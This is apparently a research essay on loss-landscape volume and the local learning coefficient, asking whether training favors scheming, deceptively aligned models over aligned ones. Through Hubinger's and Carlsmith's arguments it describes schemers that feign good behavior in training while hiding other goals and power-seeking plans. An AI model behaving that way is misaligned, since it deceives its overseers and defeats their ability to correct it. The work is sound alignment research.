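Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this method to explain why SGD avoids networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. They made such networks by "poisoning" the training loss with the extra term described earlier, which rewards mistakes on held-out "poison" examples:

loss = (1 − β) × [average of −log p on training examples] + β × [average of −log(1 − p) on poison examples]

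Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and a larger β makes the network generalize worse. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, ordinary and poisoned training both produced networks that labeled every training image correctly. On new images, the ordinary network was 97.1% accurate and the poisoned network was 28.2% accurate.

To measure the region around a network, they picked a random direction in parameter space, moved along it until the training loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance r. They repeated this for 3,000 directions and calculated

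V = ω_n × [average of r^n]

where n is the number of parameters and ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two parameters, this is just π times the average of r².

The regions around the good SVHN networks had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around the bad ones. A small difference in radius can produce such a gap. For a network with 270,000 parameters, roughly the size of another image classifier in the same paper, a radius 9% longer is enough.

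Huang and colleagues explain the difference by how close the boundary between two classes runs to the training examples. Changing the parameters slightly moves the boundary. If it lies far from every example, the predicted labels stay the same. A poisoned network's boundary wraps tightly around individual examples, so a small shift puts them on the wrong side. To test this explanation, they designed a task in which the natural solution was a circle that passed narrowly between two rings of points. SGD instead found odd-shaped boundaries that stayed farther from most of the points, so a preference for large regions can also lead training away from the intended answer.

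### Why random directions miss most of the volume

The formula for V is exact if the average covers every direction, but averaging over a few thousand directions usually gives a value far too small.

Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume is 10^500 times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction in so many dimensions is a mixture of all the axes, and it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance r given approximately by

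1/r² = average of 1/R²

where R runs over the lengths of the axes. The short axes dominate this average, so r is about 1.41 for nearly every direction. That gives an estimated volume of 10^148 instead of 10^500. The missing volume lies in directions that reach about five times as far, but the chance of picking one of them is around 1 in 10^350, so taking a million times as many samples would not help.

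Even a cube has this problem, since in 1,000 dimensions its corners are about 32 times as far from the center as the middles of its faces are. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) explains that most of the volume of high-dimensional shapes lies in long, thin extensions like these.

The region around a trained network is much less round than this ellipsoid, and Scherlis and Belrose say that the basic estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same region is almost certainly the better one.

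A lower bound is less useful for comparing two networks, since the one with the smaller estimate might have more of its volume hidden in rare directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* defends the basic method by arguing that the differences between networks are huge and that sampling 50 directions shows the same trends as sampling 500. The size of the differences is a reasonable argument, but the agreement between 50 and 500 is weaker evidence, because neither sample would contain the rare directions.

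### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. They draw a random direction u of length 1 and multiply it by a matrix P, the preconditioner, which stretches it along directions where the network's behavior seems to change slowly. The result is a vector v. They measure the distance r to the edge of the region along v, and the estimate becomes

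V = ω_n × [average of (r / |v|)^n]

Dividing by the length of v corrects for the stretching, provided P leaves volumes unchanged. In the ellipsoid example, a suitable P would multiply the long axes by √10 and divide the short ones by √10, and every direction would then give exactly 10^500.

For a real network, the preconditioner P has to come from how sharply the loss or the behavior curves in each direction. Calculating all the curvatures is feasible only for very small networks. For larger ones, they used the running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already stores during training. On their smallest network, this worked much better than the full table of curvatures, which barely improved on using no preconditioner. They found that surprising and could not fully explain it. One possibility is that the directions that are flattest near the network are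 not quite the ones in which the region extends farthest.

They also changed what counts as the edge of the region. Huang and colleagues stopped when the training loss reached a cutoff, which allows a network to change its answers as long as they remain good enough. Scherlis and Belrose stop when the network's predictions have moved too far from the original ones, whether or not those were correct. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives answer y a probability p(y) on some input and the altered network gives it q(y), then

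KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum covers all possible answers. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. They average it over a set of inputs and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats. That is about the effect of turning a 50–50 prediction into a 57–43 one on every input, so only small changes in behavior pass.

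The neighborhood includes only points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. Moving in some directions never changes the network's behavior, so the method weights the points along each line by the initialization distribution to keep the total volume finite.

### Three networks

| Network | Parameters | Inputs for measuring KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
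| Small fully connected network for handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts with 10,926 tokens in total |

For Pythia 31M, this method gave the chance of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) mentioned earlier. That is nearly 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that software commonly uses to store one. Part of the excess could come from the initialization distribution, which gives very low probability to weights that training has made unusually large. The rest could come from underestimating the volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are, and suggest checking them with a slower sampling method.

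The estimate also depends on the cutoff, as it did in the toy network. In tests on Pythia, the volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so making the cutoff 100 times stricter would lower the estimate by about 31 million orders of magnitude.

### Poisoned networks

They compared two versions of ConvNeXt, one trained normally and one poisoned using Huang and colleagues' method. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner. This also held when they measured behavior on clean training images, where both networks performed equally well. The volume therefore reflected the poisoned network's poor generalization even when the measurement included no examples of its mistakes.

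During much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around when the network's losses on ordinary test images and on the poison images sharply diverged. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poisoned loss at first only slowed the network's learning, which left its parameters less constrained, and that the network learned the extra mistakes later. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it hasn't finished learning, so comparing volumes is informative only between networks that do about equally well on the training data.

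*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* repeated the poisoning test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a cruder method, adding wrongly labeled examples to the training set. Adding about 3 wrong examples for every 100 correct ones was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs.

These results raised hopes that local volume could reveal hidden behavior such as scheming. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the estimator, tried it on deliberately misaligned models, but other methods worked better.

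### Volume as description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build a code on the earlier conversion between volume and bits. A sender and a receiver who both know the architecture want to communicate a network. The sender only has to specify the parameters precisely enough for the network to behave correctly, and this takes

log₂ (volume of the whole parameter space / volume of the region)

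bits. If one parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network works throughout an interval of width 1/8, about three bits are enough. An interval of width 1/1,024 takes about ten. In this sense, a large region holds a simple solution, where "simple" means simple for that architecture.

The minimum description length principle links volume to generalization. It favors the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help. Scherlis and Belrose apply the principle to the whole neighborhood instead of a single network. The sender can pick any network in the neighborhood and encode an unrelated message in that choice. The receiver recovers this message, so its bits don't count toward the model's description, which leaves only the bits needed to specify the neighborhood. Under their Gaussian initialization distribution,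 this number of bits also rises with the neighborhood's distance from the origin.

If two networks fit the training data equally well, the second part of the message is the same length for both, so the network with more volume has the shorter message overall. A poisoned network has to encode what the normal one encodes plus a set of mistakes, so its description is longer and its volume is smaller.

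The same reasoning explains why volume falls during training. A language model that predicts words only by how common they are can have almost any values for most of its parameters. Each further pattern it learns requires suitable values for some parameters, which reduces the volume, and each halving of the volume adds one bit to the description. Pythia's volume dropped quickly at the start of training, then declined smoothly at a roughly exponential rate.

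A follow-up by EleutherAI found that this interpretation works less well across architectures. The researchers measured untrained networks with different depths, activation functions and weight sizes. According to *Neural Redshift*, greater depth and larger weights can make the functions computed by random networks more complex, so the researchers expected those networks to have smaller volumes, but they did not. They also trained networks on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division). Training generally reduced the volume, but the final volume did not reliably predict which networks learned the task. Networks with ReLU and networks with GELU, a smoother variant, had similar volumes, although more of the GELU networks came to generalize. Comparing a schemer with an aligned model of the same architecture would avoid some of this problem, but the result is a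 reason not to treat local volume as a general measure of complexity.

### What happens with more data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* shows that a smaller region can go with better generalization when the networks being compared have learned from different amounts of data. The link between small regions and bad generalization seen with poisoning is therefore not a general rule.

The researchers trained networks on subsets of MNIST, from 60 images to all 60,000, and measured the volume around each network using its training loss on the same 60 images. Every network fitted those images. The network trained on only 60 images had the largest volume and the lowest accuracy on new images, about 67.5%. The network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume and an accuracy of 97.7%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, and it held whether the researchers compared the longest, average or shortest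 distances to the edge.

So networks that generalize very well exist even when there are only 60 training images, but training doesn't find them, plausibly because their volume is small. Adding data helps because the network trained on 60 images makes mistakes on the new ones, which raises its loss above the cutoff, and its region disappears. Regions around better networks also shrink, but more slowly, until they are the largest ones left.

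On several image datasets, the volume around trained networks followed a power law in the number of training images D. For one MNIST network, the longest distance to the edge was proportional to D^−0.18, so ten times as much data shortened it by about a third. Because the network has 235,000 parameters, this shortening reduces the volume by around 43,000 orders of magnitude.

A small region can thus result from learning a lot about the task or from memorizing wrong labels. For the same number of added examples, wrong labels shrank the volume more than correct ones, which suggests that most small regions generalize badly and a few generalize extremely well. Description length leads to the same conclusion. A detailed theory of handwriting takes many bits to describe and explains nothing that a crude rule doesn't when there are only 60 images, but with 60,000 it can make up for its length by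 predicting labels that the crude rule gets wrong.

When the training data stayed the same, networks with larger volumes tended to generalize better. Training with small batches and training with sharpness-aware minimization each produced networks with larger volumes and somewhat higher accuracy than the alternatives. This comparison is relevant to scheming if the schemer and the aligned model have had the same training, but a schemer that has learned more about the world than an aligned model could have a smaller volume for that reason alone.

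Modular arithmetic was an exception even with the training data fixed. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and the volume shrank steadily, while accuracy on new problems rose dramatically. This is the grokking described earlier. The network ends up with an algorithm that is simple in the ordinary sense, because it uses the cyclic structure of the problem, and other researchers have found that networks become easier to compress as they grok. An algorithm can have a short description and still require finely tuned parameters, because local volume measures how many bits one particular code needs, and a more efficient code may need far fewer.

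### Regions the method does not count

On modular arithmetic and the spiral-shaped swiss roll task, trained networks sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on more data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that this doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, because many small regions can have more total volume than a few large ones. The differences in size were also no greater than those between runs with different random starts.

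The total volume of a behavior is the sum of the volumes of all the regions that implement it, and a measurement around one trained network covers only one of those regions. Some of the others contain the same network with its neurons reordered. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the number of these equivalent settings as (m!)^h for a network with h hidden layers of m neurons each, but the copies largely cancel when the volumes of two behaviors are compared, as noted earlier.

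The reordered copies aren't always separate regions. Zhao and colleagues describe a proof that adding one spare neuron to each layer of a minimal tanh network joins all the copies into one connected region.

The straight-line rule can miss volume even within a connected region. If a network's output is w₁·w₂·x, every pair of positive weights with a product of 1 computes the same function. These pairs form an infinitely long curve, but a straight line from any point on it soon leaves the narrow band where the product is close to 1. The method measures only the part of the band that straight lines from the starting point can reach without leaving the band.

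Regions that implement the same behavior through different internal algorithms are a bigger problem, because one behavior might allow many more such algorithms than another, so their numbers need not cancel. Training again from new random weights can find more of these algorithms, but only those that SGD tends to reach, so a count of them would reflect SGD's bias as well as the behavior's volume.

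## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The volume around a trained network depends on how large a rise in loss one tolerates. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings make the same predictions.

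### From flat directions to an exponent

A minimum of the loss is degenerate if the parameters can move away from it in some direction without changing the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount keeps the loss at zero, so the minimum is a line instead of a point.

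Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through V(c), the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ≈ k · c^λ · (log 1/c)^(m − 1)

where λ is the LLC, k is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V(c) is proportional to c^λ.

At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises like a bowl in all N dimensions and reaches c at a distance proportional to √c in each of them. The volume is proportional to (√c)^N, so λ is N/2. A steeper bowl has a smaller k but the same exponent. A flat direction keeps its full width as c shrinks, so it adds nothing to λ. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. Degenerate minima therefore have an LLC below N/2.

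Two losses show the difference on a unit square, where parameters a and b each run from 0 to 1. The loss a² + b² has an ordinary minimum at one corner. The loss (ab)² is zero along two whole edges, because it vanishes if either parameter is zero. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the region within tolerance for the first loss is a quarter circle of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.000079. For the second loss, it is the region where ab is at most 0.01, which has an area of 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.056, roughly 700 times larger.

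| Tolerance | Area for a² + b² | Area for (ab)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.056 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | about 10,000 |

The exponents are 1 and 1/2. Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance divides the first area by 100. The second area has multiplicity 2, which adds a logarithmic factor that slows its decline, so the same cuts divide it by 5.9 and then 7.1. With multiplicity 1, each cut would divide it by 10.

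In terms of description length, the LLC is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the region each time the tolerance halves.

### Trading fit against degeneracy

Watanabe used the exponent to work out which regions of parameter space a Bayesian learner favors. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight in the posterior, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. For n data points and an average loss of L per data point at the region's minimum,

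F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

The posterior multiplies the prior density of each parameter setting by exp(−n × its loss). A setting whose loss is many times 1/n above the minimum has almost no weight compared with the minimum. Most of the weight therefore lies in the region where the loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum, which has a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

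We can also read the two terms as the two parts of a message, one describing the data and the other the model. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a code whose messages are only about λ·log n longer than the shortest possible message, provided the network can represent the true distribution of the data.

The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, but its LLC is 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when n / log n = 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which happens at about 9,100 data points. The posterior favors the simpler solution below that point and the more accurate one above it.

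If a schemer and an aligned model have the same training loss, their free energies differ only in the λ·log n term, ignoring lower-order terms. A difference of 1 in the LLC then gives odds of about n to 1 in favor of the more degenerate model, or a million to one with a million data points. This holds only if the losses match very closely. At a million data points, a difference of 0.001 in the average loss changes the free energy by 1,000, as much as a difference of 72 in the LLC.

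### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Exact values of the LLC are known for only a few kinds of model, including deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper limit on the LLC for three-layer networks with a range of smooth activation functions.

For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the parameters wander around the trained setting w*. Each step combines a small move down the gradient, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. In theory, a long enough walk visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

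exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ·|w − w*|²)

where β controls how strongly the walk avoids high loss and γ controls how tightly it stays near w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

We can see why this works by looking at one direction, in which the loss rises by ½hx² at a distance x. If we ignore the pull towards w*, the walk's values of x follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The curvature h cancels because the walk moves less far in a steep direction but the loss rises faster there. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ gives 1/4 and a flat one gives 0, as in the volume formula.

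Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates were close to the known values. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero, so comparing their losses alone would not have distinguished them.

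### Stages in small language models

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC while training a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They marked a new stage wherever the LLC curve leveled off, then looked for changes in what the model had learned.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
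|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, and the use of a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attending to the previous token, the first part of the induction mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete that mechanism |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Training runs with different random seeds went through similar stages. The LLC mostly rose, as the free-energy formula suggests it will when a model becomes more accurate but less simple, but it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, though no theory yet fully explains these stages.

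They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, its LLC dropped sharply while many weights in its normalization layers went to zero. Over the same period, the model improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so a falling LLC doesn't guarantee that a model is becoming more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

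*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied the method to single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the same two-layer models. The heads had similar LLCs early in training but diverged later. Heads that ended with low LLCs carried out simple algorithms such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high LLCs had memorized particular phrases. This fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity, at least for components of one small model.

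### Compression and larger models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between the LLC and description length on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest set that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed more values. Over a range of training checkpoints for each model, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98.

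The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in most of these models both quantities rise steadily during training and would be correlated even without a direct connection. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. When Urdshals and colleagues instead compressed the models by factoring their weight matrices, the relationship was looser, and for the largest model it flattened out late in training.

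The estimates are also implausibly small. Degeneracy should bring the true value below N/2, which is about 3.5 billion for the largest model, but the estimates are in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues consider them unrealistic and compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

The settings themselves may explain part of the problem. By a formula that Ji and colleagues give for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

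½ × nβh / (γ + nβh)

to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. A direction with curvature 10 then contributes 1/4, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005, although the true LLC would count both as 1/2. The estimate mostly registers the steepest directions.

Loosening the pull towards w* would not solve this alone. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the walk should cover the whole minimum without reaching neighboring ones. It is not clear that any setting achieves this in a large model. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that walks with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended almost entirely on the pull rather than the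 loss.

They therefore measured the curvatures directly for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks. The curvatures ran continuously from large to small, with no clear divide between constrained and flat directions. The number of constrained directions in a model like this therefore depends on the resolution, much as its volume does. Making the measurement a hundred times more sensitive raised the count roughly fifteenfold, with no sign of leveling off.

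Rankings of LLC estimates may be more useful than their absolute values. Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each component in the fully trained model and measured how much the predictions changed when they removed that component. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Reinforcement learning

The usual posterior assumes a fixed training set, which reinforcement learning does not have. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) therefore reweight each recorded episode according to how likely the policy under evaluation would have been to produce it. They also replace the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward. The free-energy formula then still holds under certain conditions. For example, it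 holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent the best policy.

To see whether ordinary training behaves similarly, they trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped quickly and the estimated LLC rose.

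The critical amount of data in the free-energy formula may explain why a crude policy can last. If the cheese is nearly always in the corner, always going there loses little reward, so it takes a lot of data for a more complex policy's advantage to outweigh its higher LLC. This applies to the idealized Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how closely gradient descent follows it.

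The same gap exists outside reinforcement learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that SGD also favors a low LLC, but the theory has established this only for Bayesian learning with large amounts of data. The theory also assumes independent data points, which is a reasonable approximation for chunks of pretraining text. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain the capabilities that models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

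### What the exponent leaves out

A low LLC means that a solution is simple for one particular network, not that it has a short description. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as one that copies its input, and f₂ is a large random table. If f₁ is correct, the best setting is w = 1. The error is proportional to the distance from that setting, so the squared error is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the best setting is w = 0, where the error grows only as w⁸ and the squared error as w¹⁶. The LLC is then 1/16, so by the LLC, the random table is simpler than the copying function in this model.

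Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because a real network's parameters work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. But it shows that a preference for low LLCs can't explain why networks favor simple functions without evidence that simple functions have low LLCs in real networks. Any argument based on schemers or aligned models having simpler goals needs the same evidence.

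The LLC also omits the constant k. In the earlier example of a network with 270,000 parameters, a radius 9% longer gave about 10^10,000 times the volume. If both regions surround ordinary minima, each has an LLC of exactly 135,000. If the narrower region's LLC were 1 lower, it would take around 10^10,000 data points for its volume to match the wider region's. If its LLC were 1,000 lower, about 10 billion would be enough. So comparing LLCs can show whether schemers or aligned models have more volume only if the LLCs differ by enough, given the amount of data, to outweigh differences in k.

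One reason to leave k out is that the volume V(c) can change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any such change. Similarly, the initialization distribution affects only the lower-order terms in the free-energy formula, as long as it gives the region some probability. Elliott and colleagues point out that these terms can still matter a great deal when data are limited.

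### Why local volume gave a slope of N/2

Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia 31M was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power N/2, as it would be for a bowl with no flat directions. The image classifier ConvNeXt gave a similar result for cutoffs between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. The LLC can be at most N/2, and studies of real networks find lower values.

One of the two explanations they suggest is that they used KL divergence instead of the training loss. On a fixed set of texts, the training loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a network can move probability among the other tokens without changing the loss. The KL divergence penalizes those changes too, which leaves fewer flat directions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ji and colleagues also used KL divergence. Their count of constrained directions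 can't exceed N/2 for a component with N parameters, and it rose about fifteenfold as they made the measurement more sensitive, so it must have started far below that limit in a typical component.

They also suggest that the Gaussian initialization distribution limits how much volume a flat direction can contribute. It is less clear how this would raise the exponent, since the limit doesn't change as the cutoff gets stricter.

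How the region was sampled may matter more. For the loss (u + v)² again, the settings within a bounded area that have a loss below c form a strip whose area is proportional to √c, so the true exponent is 1/2. A straight line from the center in a random direction leaves the strip at a distance r proportional to √c. The estimate averages r², which is proportional to c, so it gives an exponent of 1, or N/2. Only lines that run almost exactly along the strip would reveal the smaller exponent, and with 31 million parameters, a random direction is almost never one of them. Hoogland and colleagues similarly note that random slices through a loss landscape tend to show its curvature but not its degeneracy.

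Noisy sampling could help settle the question. Scherlis and Belrose propose running the walk at a series of temperatures, from one where the loss has no influence to one where it dominates. Combining the average losses from these runs would give the volume itself, including the constant k, but the runs would take much longer than sampling along straight lines.

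## Does a free choice of goal give schemers more volume?

A schemer behaves well in training whatever its final goal is. If some of a network's parameters encode that goal, changing them doesn't affect a schemer's training loss, so they are flat directions. An aligned model behaves well because of its goal, so most changes to the same parameters would raise its loss. In terms of parameter volume, the counting argument is then that schemers should fill more of the low-loss space because they leave more parameters free to vary.

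A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed out that the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and that whatever random bits come next in memory can supply the schemer's goal. On this view, the large number of possible schemer goals and the short description of a schemer are two ways of describing the same advantage. Either can be used in an argument, but multiplying them together would count the advantage twice.

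### Three reasons to follow the Bible

Hubinger gave the most detailed version of the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris. In it, God wants people to follow the Bible, and three people do so perfectly. Jesus Christ wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible because he is afraid of going to hell.

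| Hubinger's term | Example | What the goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Christ | Everything the developers want |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | Where to find out what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | Any long-term goal |

Christ and Luther both count as aligned here, and Pascal is the schemer. Hubinger assumes training so varied that all three models fully understand what the developers want and score perfectly. He then splits the complexity of each model into three parts:

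complexity = world model + optimizer + goal

The world model is what the network knows about how things work, and the optimizer is the procedure that finds actions that serve a goal. All three models need roughly the same world model and optimizer, so only the goal makes their volumes differ.

Christ's goal has to contain the whole training objective. Luther's can be shorter because it only has to point to the right part of the world model, but a very short pointer may pick out the wrong thing. For example, a duckling can use "the first thing I see" as a pointer to its mother, but if a person raised it, it will follow the person. An AI's pointer might similarly have to distinguish what its developers want from what one of them says or what a particular computer records. Pascal's goal can be as short as "paperclips, in the long run".

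Hubinger concludes that simplicity favors schemers once the training objective is complex enough, because only their goal doesn't have to become more complex with it. *Sticky goals*, a proposal for experiments on the question, also compares the roughly constant complexity of making a goal long-term with the rising complexity of a pointer to the training objective. *How complex are myopic imitators* makes a similar estimate for fine-tuned language models, counting the length of the algorithm that fine-tuning connects to the output but not the world model. That estimate assumes that only simplicity affects which program training finds.

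Hubinger compares only the simplest goal in each class, but we can limit how much this shortcut misses. Suppose goals are written in a code where a goal of b bits has probability 2^−b. The probabilities of all goals together can't exceed 1. If the aligned goal takes 30 bits and the simplest schemer goal takes 10, that schemer goal is 2^20 (about a million) times as probable as the aligned one. All the schemer goals together can be at most 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable. However many schemer goals there are, a free choice among them gives schemers an advantage of at most as many bits as it takes to specify the aligned goal.

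### What k free parameters are worth

The same idea can be expressed with the LLC. The following calculation is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose that k parameters encode the goal. This k is unrelated to the constant in the volume formula. In an aligned model, each of them is an ordinary parameter that training fixes, so each adds 1/2 to the LLC. In a schemer, they are free and add nothing, so the schemer's LLC is lower by k/2. By the free-energy formula, with n data points and equal loss, this multiplies the schemer's share of the posterior by about n^(k/2).

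However, a schemer may also need machinery that an aligned model can do without, such as a plan for gaining power later and a way to conceal it. If this pins down m further parameters, the factor becomes

n^((k − m)/2)

With a million data points, it takes these values:

| Free goal parameters (k) | Extra pinned parameters (m) | Schemer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10^30 |
| 10 | 4 | 10^18 |
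| 10 | 10 | 1 (no advantage) |
| 10 | 16 | 10^−18 |

Schemers have more volume when k > m, and aligned models have more when k < m. More data widens the gap in either case. The absolute sizes of k and m don't matter, so a schemer with 1,000 free goal parameters and 990 extra pinned ones has the same advantage as the one in the first row. Showing that k is large therefore isn't enough to determine which kind of model has more volume without also knowing about m.

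As before, a tiny difference in loss can outweigh the schemer's advantage in volume. The advantage of 10^30 in the first row disappears if the schemer's average loss is 0.00007 higher, which could happen if scheming takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use for the task.

The calculation adds 1/2 to the LLC for every pinned parameter, which is sometimes too much. *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 essay on singular learning theory, describes a computer that occasionally misreads a symbol of its own program. If the program still gives the right answer after one misreading of a particular symbol, the loss grows no faster than the cube of the error probability, and that symbol adds at most 1/3 to the LLC. Of two programs with the same length and accuracy, the one with built-in redundancy therefore has a higher posterior probability. A schemer's extra reasoning would add less than m/2 to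 the LLC if it had such redundancy, but redundancy in an aligned model's goal would reduce that goal's contribution too. According to the essay, it is not known whether neural network training favors this sort of error correction.

### Carlsmith's 50 parameters

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save on its goal, starting with the parameters needed to store a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network.

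Even this overstates the schemers' advantage, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it. Its free choice of goal therefore helps only in turning a concept the model already has into a goal.

Carlsmith imagines the world model as a database and the goal as the location of one entry. "Pleasure" might be entry 15, which takes 4 bits to write down, and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of "wabi-sabi" might be entry 125,355, which takes 17. With 50 bits, a model can point to any one of 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Suppose each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest goal of a high-scoring non-schemer is about as hard to point to as the average concept. Then the non-schemer needs at most 50 more parameters than a schemer to point to its goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The estimate applies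 to an aligned model only if the intended goal is also no harder to point to than average. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be quite small.

Whether saving 50 parameters matters depends on why SGD would favor simple models. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other useful work. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would barely improve performance.

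A difference of 50 parameters matters a great deal by volume. If each parameter takes one bit, the odds are 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1. The other trillion parameters do not change these odds, because they contribute the same volume to both models and cancel out. The odds are higher if the 50 parameters are ordinary ones in the sense of the LLC. With n = one million data points, each parameter has to be right to about one part in a thousand, which takes ten bits instead of one, and the factor becomes n^25, or 10^150. A parameter that only needs the right sign halves the volume once and adds nothing to the LLC.

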